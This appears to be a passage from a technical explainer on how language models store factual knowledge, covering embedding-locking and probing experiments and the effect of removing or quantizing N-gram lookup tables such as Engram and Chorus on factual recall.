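Locking at a later layer has a related complication, because the earlier blocks still process the real subject. Hochman and colleagues supplied the vector from the sufficient layer only to the blocks above it and gave the earlier blocks another subject's vectors. Llama then lost the right answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.1%. Later token positions had evidently taken information from the subject before its vector reached the sufficient layer.

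A wrong answer with a locked embedding could just mean that later blocks can't handle raw embeddings. Geva and colleagues ran a similar experiment on words outside the subject, such as "is owned by". The extraction rate was 0.05 when later attention received the raw embeddings of these words, compared with 0.59 when it received their vectors after the first block. Such words don't need enriching with facts about a particular person or company, so much of the failure may have come from the format of the raw embeddings. The same could happen with a name.

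To test whether the vectors' format causes the failures, one could train a linear map on some subjects to translate layer-0 vectors into the format of a later layer, then lock the translated vectors of other subjects. If the model then answered correctly far more often, the format would have been the main problem. If it still failed, the embedding rows probably lack the information in a form that a linear map can extract.

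### Why might a model ignore readable information?

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some only on past-tense sentences, so that tense couldn't help with the task. In one type of network, a probe still told past from present with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the same network was trained on mixed tenses.

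Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors used to start training. With random starting vectors, accuracy in the same type of network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, where guessing would get 50%. Pretrained word vectors can therefore bring in information that a later task doesn't need.

A language model's embedding rows differ because the model learns them on the same task it later performs. If Merkel's row reflects German, that probably helped the model predict something in the training texts, but this may have been the words that tend to follow her name rather than the answer to a question about her mother tongue.

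In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information from BERT's vectors to test more directly whether the model uses it. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no new probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction before removal | Word prediction after removal |
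|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% |

Deleting as many random directions as were deleted for part of speech lowered word-prediction accuracy only to 89.7%, so most of the damage from removing part of speech came from losing that property or something closely related to it. The probe also detected the start of a phrase well, but removing that property didn't hurt BERT's predictions at all. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal. *Probing via Prompting* reached a similar conclusion for GPT-2 by removing the attention heads that mattered most for each property.

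In these BERT experiments, the researchers changed the vectors just before the final prediction, so BERT might have already used the phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, as they point out. A change at layer 0 rules out that explanation because it comes before any of the model's processing. If deleting everything a probe can read about language from the rows for Angela and Merkel didn't affect the answer, that would be good evidence that the model doesn't need that information.

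A changed answer would be more ambiguous. The rows also identify the name, so deleting many directions could make Merkel's row too similar to other rows for the later MLPs to retrieve her entry. Random deletions of the same size would help to rule this out, as would checking facts unrelated to language. If the model no longer gave "German" but still identified Merkel as a politician, the deletion would have removed something specific to her language without removing what identifies her.

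## Do models with larger lookup tables keep facts in them?

Some recent language models have extra lookup tables alongside the ordinary embedding table. Researchers can switch off the extra tables and see which answers change, while the name in the question still reaches the model through its ordinary embedding rows. In most of the models tested, this reduces performance far more on factual questions than on reading comprehension. But part of the drop probably comes from removing something the rest of the model has learned to rely on, and models with these tables recall few more facts than models of the same size without them.

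### Why index a table by pairs of tokens?

An ordinary embedding table has one row per token, so names that have a token in common share a row. A table indexed by two consecutive tokens can give each pair its own row. In the earlier example of the four athletes, Milo Fenn and Milo Holt would each have a row, and each row could contain the right sport. The Eiffel Tower and the Willis Tower would have different rows at "Tower", because the token before it differs. A table indexed by three tokens does the same for longer names. Such sequences of two or more tokens are called N-grams.

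Designers also want to reduce the work the model has to do. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that transformers use their early layers to rebuild what a fixed table could store. They cite an earlier experiment that translated a model's vector for the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" into words, layer by layer. In the first two layers, the vector stood for a country in the United Kingdom. By layer 5 it stood for the wife of the Prince of Wales, and only at layer 6 for Diana. In *FactorEngram*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about phrases such as "Mount Everest". A table can also hold billions of parameters while adding little computation, because the model reads only a few rows per token.

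Some added tables are indexed by single tokens rather than N-grams. Google's Gemma 3n has per-layer embeddings, which give each token more rows for use in later layers. This adds storage, but each table still has only one row for "Tower".

### How Engram works

Cheng and colleagues, who work at DeepSeek and Peking University, call their design Engram. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", it does the following at the Merkel position:

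1. It treats tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters or a leading space as the same token. This shrinks a vocabulary of about 129,000 by 23%.

2. It takes the last two tokens, "Angela Merkel", and the last three, "of Angela Merkel".

3. It converts each sequence into row numbers. There are nearly 10 billion possible pairs, too many for a row each, so a fixed formula called a hash function assigns them to a much smaller table. Unrelated pairs sometimes land on the same row. Engram therefore uses eight heads for pairs and eight for triples, each with its own hash function and table. Two pairs that share a row in one head will almost always have different rows in the others. Joined end to end, the 16 rows form a vector e.

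4. It decides how much of this to let through. If h is the running vector at Merkel and d its length, the gate is

α = σ( norm(h) · norm(W_K e) / √d )

where norm rescales a vector to a standard size, W_K is a learned matrix, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Engram multiplies α by W_V e, where W_V is another learned matrix. If the rows don't fit the context, α can be close to zero.

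5. It mixes in a little of the output from nearby earlier positions and adds the result to the running vector, just before the block's attention.

The rows depend only on the tokens, so the pair "Angela Merkel" always retrieves the same eight rows. Only the gate depends on the rest of the text. Yang and colleagues point out that a single gate can't separate the meanings of a phrase like "the bank", because it scales the whole vector up or down. For the same reason, it can't strengthen Merkel's mother tongue relative to her occupation. If her rows contain both facts, later parts of the model have to select the relevant one.

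The main model has 30 blocks and 26.7 billion parameters, 5.7 billion of them in the tables, which feed into layers 2 and 15. To find out where a table works best, Cheng and colleagues tried every position in a smaller 12-layer model. Layer 2 was better than layer 1, and results got worse in deeper layers. They argue that the gate needs one round of attention to gather some context, and that a table in a deeper layer comes after the model has already done much of the work of combining tokens.

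### What does the model lose without its tables?

Cheng and colleagues set Engram's output to zero when testing the trained model and left everything else unchanged.

| Type of test | Share of the score kept | Share lost | Best-documented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 29–44% | 56–71% | TriviaQA (general-knowledge quiz) kept 29% |
| Reading comprehension | 81–93% | 7–19% | C3 (questions on Chinese texts) kept 93% |

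In a reading test, attention can retrieve the information from the text, but a factual question contains only the name and the relation.

The comparison slightly overstates how much reading comprehension the model kept, because guessing earns points on multiple-choice tests. If accuracy on a four-option test fell from 78% to 63%, the model would have kept 81% of its score but only 72% of its lead over the 25% expected from guessing. Even 72% is far more than it kept on factual questions.

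Running the model without Engram directly tests whether its answers depend on the tables, which a probe does not. Removing an ordinary embedding row removes the name itself, but without Engram the model still receives the tokens for Angela and Merkel. Its early layers could in principle combine them as they do in other models.

The experiment doesn't show what the rows contain, though. They might hold "German", or only a vector that combines the name's tokens, which later MLPs use as a key to retrieve the language. Cheng and colleagues also found that the vectors at layer 5 of the Engram model were most similar to those at about layer 12 of a model without tables, which suggests that the tables do at least some of this combining.

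That second model had the same number of parameters and the same training data, but it had more experts in place of the tables. Experts are alternative MLPs, and the model routes each token to a few of them.

| Test | Without tables | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 48.8% | 50.7% |
| PopQA (facts about mostly little-known subjects) | 19.2% | 19.4% |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 50.9% | 55.9% |

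Engram's lookup tables brought only a small gain on factual questions and a larger one on reasoning. If the model keeps 29% of its TriviaQA score with the tables off, it answers only about 15% of the questions correctly, far below the 48.8% for the model trained without tables. A transformer can evidently store nearly as many facts without tables. When a model has them, training seems to move facts, or the keys for retrieving them, into the tables more than it adds new facts.

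### Would removing any part do as much damage?

As with locked embeddings, some of the damage may occur because the later layers receive vectors unlike any in training, regardless of what the tables store. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this problem, so they focus on the contrast between factual questions and reading rather than on the factual loss alone.

That contrast doesn't appear in every model. Han, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits*, set the N-gram tables of three released models to zero. Each cell shows the score with and without the N-gram tables.

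| Model | PopQA | Reading (Belebele) | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 44.2 → 20.9 | 93.9 → 89.1 | 96.4 → 95.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 36.3 → 26.6 | 93.9 → 91.9 | 87.6 → 83.0 |
| LongCat-Flash-Lite | 26.6 → 11.8 | 85.7 → 25.9 | 90.8 → 13.0 |

DeepSeek's model, which uses Engram, lost more than half its PopQA score but almost none of its maths ability, a pattern that general disruption does not easily explain. LongCat lost nearly all its abilities, and its reading score fell to about the level of guessing among four options. So although its PopQA loss was similar to DeepSeek's, it is not evidence that the tables hold facts.

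In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on two of these models. DeepSeek's PopQA score fell by 36.8 points, from 52.4% to 15.6%, and Qwen's by 12.9 points, from 39.6% to 26.7%. The two studies used different PopQA questions and prompts, which may explain why DeepSeek's loss is much larger in this study than in the other. In both studies, DeepSeek lost a much greater share of its score than Qwen.

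In a milder test, Chen and colleagues kept the tables but stored each number in about one bit instead of eight, so the model still received a rough version of its usual vectors. DeepSeek's PopQA score fell by 3.9 points. It didn't fall when the rough tables determined only the gates, but it fell by 4.0 points when they supplied only the content that the gates let through. The loss therefore came from the content, and it was greatest for obscure subjects, at 6.2 points for the least popular quarter and 1.5 for the most popular.

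One question was who wrote *The Pianoplayers*. The model correctly answered Anthony Burgess with the full tables, but Ellen Gilchrist, another novelist, with the rough ones. The gates were between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three tokens of "Pianoplayers", but only 0.035 on the "The" before them. The rough tables preserved the relation, authorship, but changed the answer for this book, as one would expect if the damage affected stored information about it. This is only one example, but the experiment as a whole is better evidence than setting the tables to zero, because using rough tables disturbs the rest of the model much less.

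### A fact quiz for small models

Kocur (2026), in *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?*, trained models with and without N-gram tables on Polish texts printed before 1918. The tables come from Chorus, a module by Chung and Du with two tables for pairs of tokens and two for triples. Chorus adds the tables' output to the input embedding and, in every second block, adds a gated version of that output to the vectors that attention copies between positions.

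The quiz has 688 scored questions on subjects such as capitals, rivers, authors and dates. For each, the model gets an opening such as "The capital of France is", in the Polish spelling of the period, and rates between 47 and 72 possible answers. A question counts as correct if the model rates the right answer highest, so guessing would score about 2% or less. In the main comparison, Chorus added about as many parameters as the rest of the model had.

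| Model size without Chorus | Plain model | With Chorus | Chorus with N-gram tables set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 7.6% | 8.9% | 5.4% |
| 47 million | 12.3% | 14.6% | 6.0% |
| 107 million | 16.1% | 21.1% | 4.5% |
| 204 million | 23.0% | 21.8% | 5.4% |
| 349 million | 23.3% | 24.0% | 6.7% |

The results resemble Engram's. The tables made little consistent difference to how many facts a model recalled, but setting them to zero made every model recall fewer facts than a plain model of its size. In the three largest models, the drop was more than 70%. The tables gave a clear gain only at 107 million parameters, and even that gain is uncertain, because two training runs of the same plain model also differed by more than chance would explain on Kocur's statistical test.

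Other results from the study suggest that the scores measured with the tables set to zero exaggerate how many facts the tables hold. One version of the 107-million-parameter model had N-gram tables of only about 20,000 rows each. The vocabulary of 8,000 tokens allows 64 million pairs, so thousands of possible pairs shared each row. This model scored 15.3% on the quiz, slightly less than the 16.1% of a version with the rest of the Chorus module but no N-gram tables, so the small tables had brought no gain. Yet setting them to zero roughly halved the model's score, to 7.3%.

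How much a model depends on its tables also varies with the learning rate used in training. Of two 349-million-parameter models with tables of the same size, the one trained with a low learning rate fell from 26.6% to 10.9% without its tables, while the one trained with a rate eight times as high fell from 24.1% to 5.7%.

When Kocur rounded the tables of a 47-million-parameter model to two bits per number, its predictions of ordinary text also got worse, by more than the tables had improved them. Small models may be especially sensitive to rounding, since DeepSeek's much larger model still did well on most tasks with its tables rounded to about one bit per number.

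The study covers a single collection of old Polish texts, and its largest model with Chorus is tiny by current standards. Kocur chose the facts and asked about some of them in two ways, which makes the statistical test results look more certain than they are. The scoring method may also favour N-gram tables when an answer has several tokens.

### How much do these tables resemble layer 0?

An N-gram row is fixed, like an ordinary embedding row, since the same tokens always retrieve it. But it depends on two or more tokens, so it can hold a fact about a particular full name. Evidence that a model uses such rows therefore doesn't show that it gets the same facts from the separate rows for "Angela" and "Merkel".

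The rows also enter the model later than the token embeddings do. Engram's first table contributes after a round of attention and an MLP, and its second about halfway through the network, so a probe on the raw embeddings would detect neither. Unlike the embedding lookup, Engram adjusts each row's contribution to suit the context. Chen and colleagues compared two uses of "a good" in DeepSeek's model. The model read the same row both times, but the sum of the squared gates was 57 times as large in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason".

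Averages of ordinary embedding rows don't seem to replace learned N-gram rows. *NGM* (Qu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) took six existing models and, without further training, fed averages of the last few tokens' embeddings into some of their later layers. Scores on PopQA rose by at most 0.3 points. This fits the argument that rows shared between names can hold little about any one of them, but the evidence is weak because the models had no training in using the extra input and their running vectors already included the current token's embedding.

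Chorus comes closest to layer 0 because part of its output joins the input embedding before the first block. But Kocur zeroed the tables everywhere at once, so the quiz results don't show how much of the loss came from the input and how much from the later blocks.
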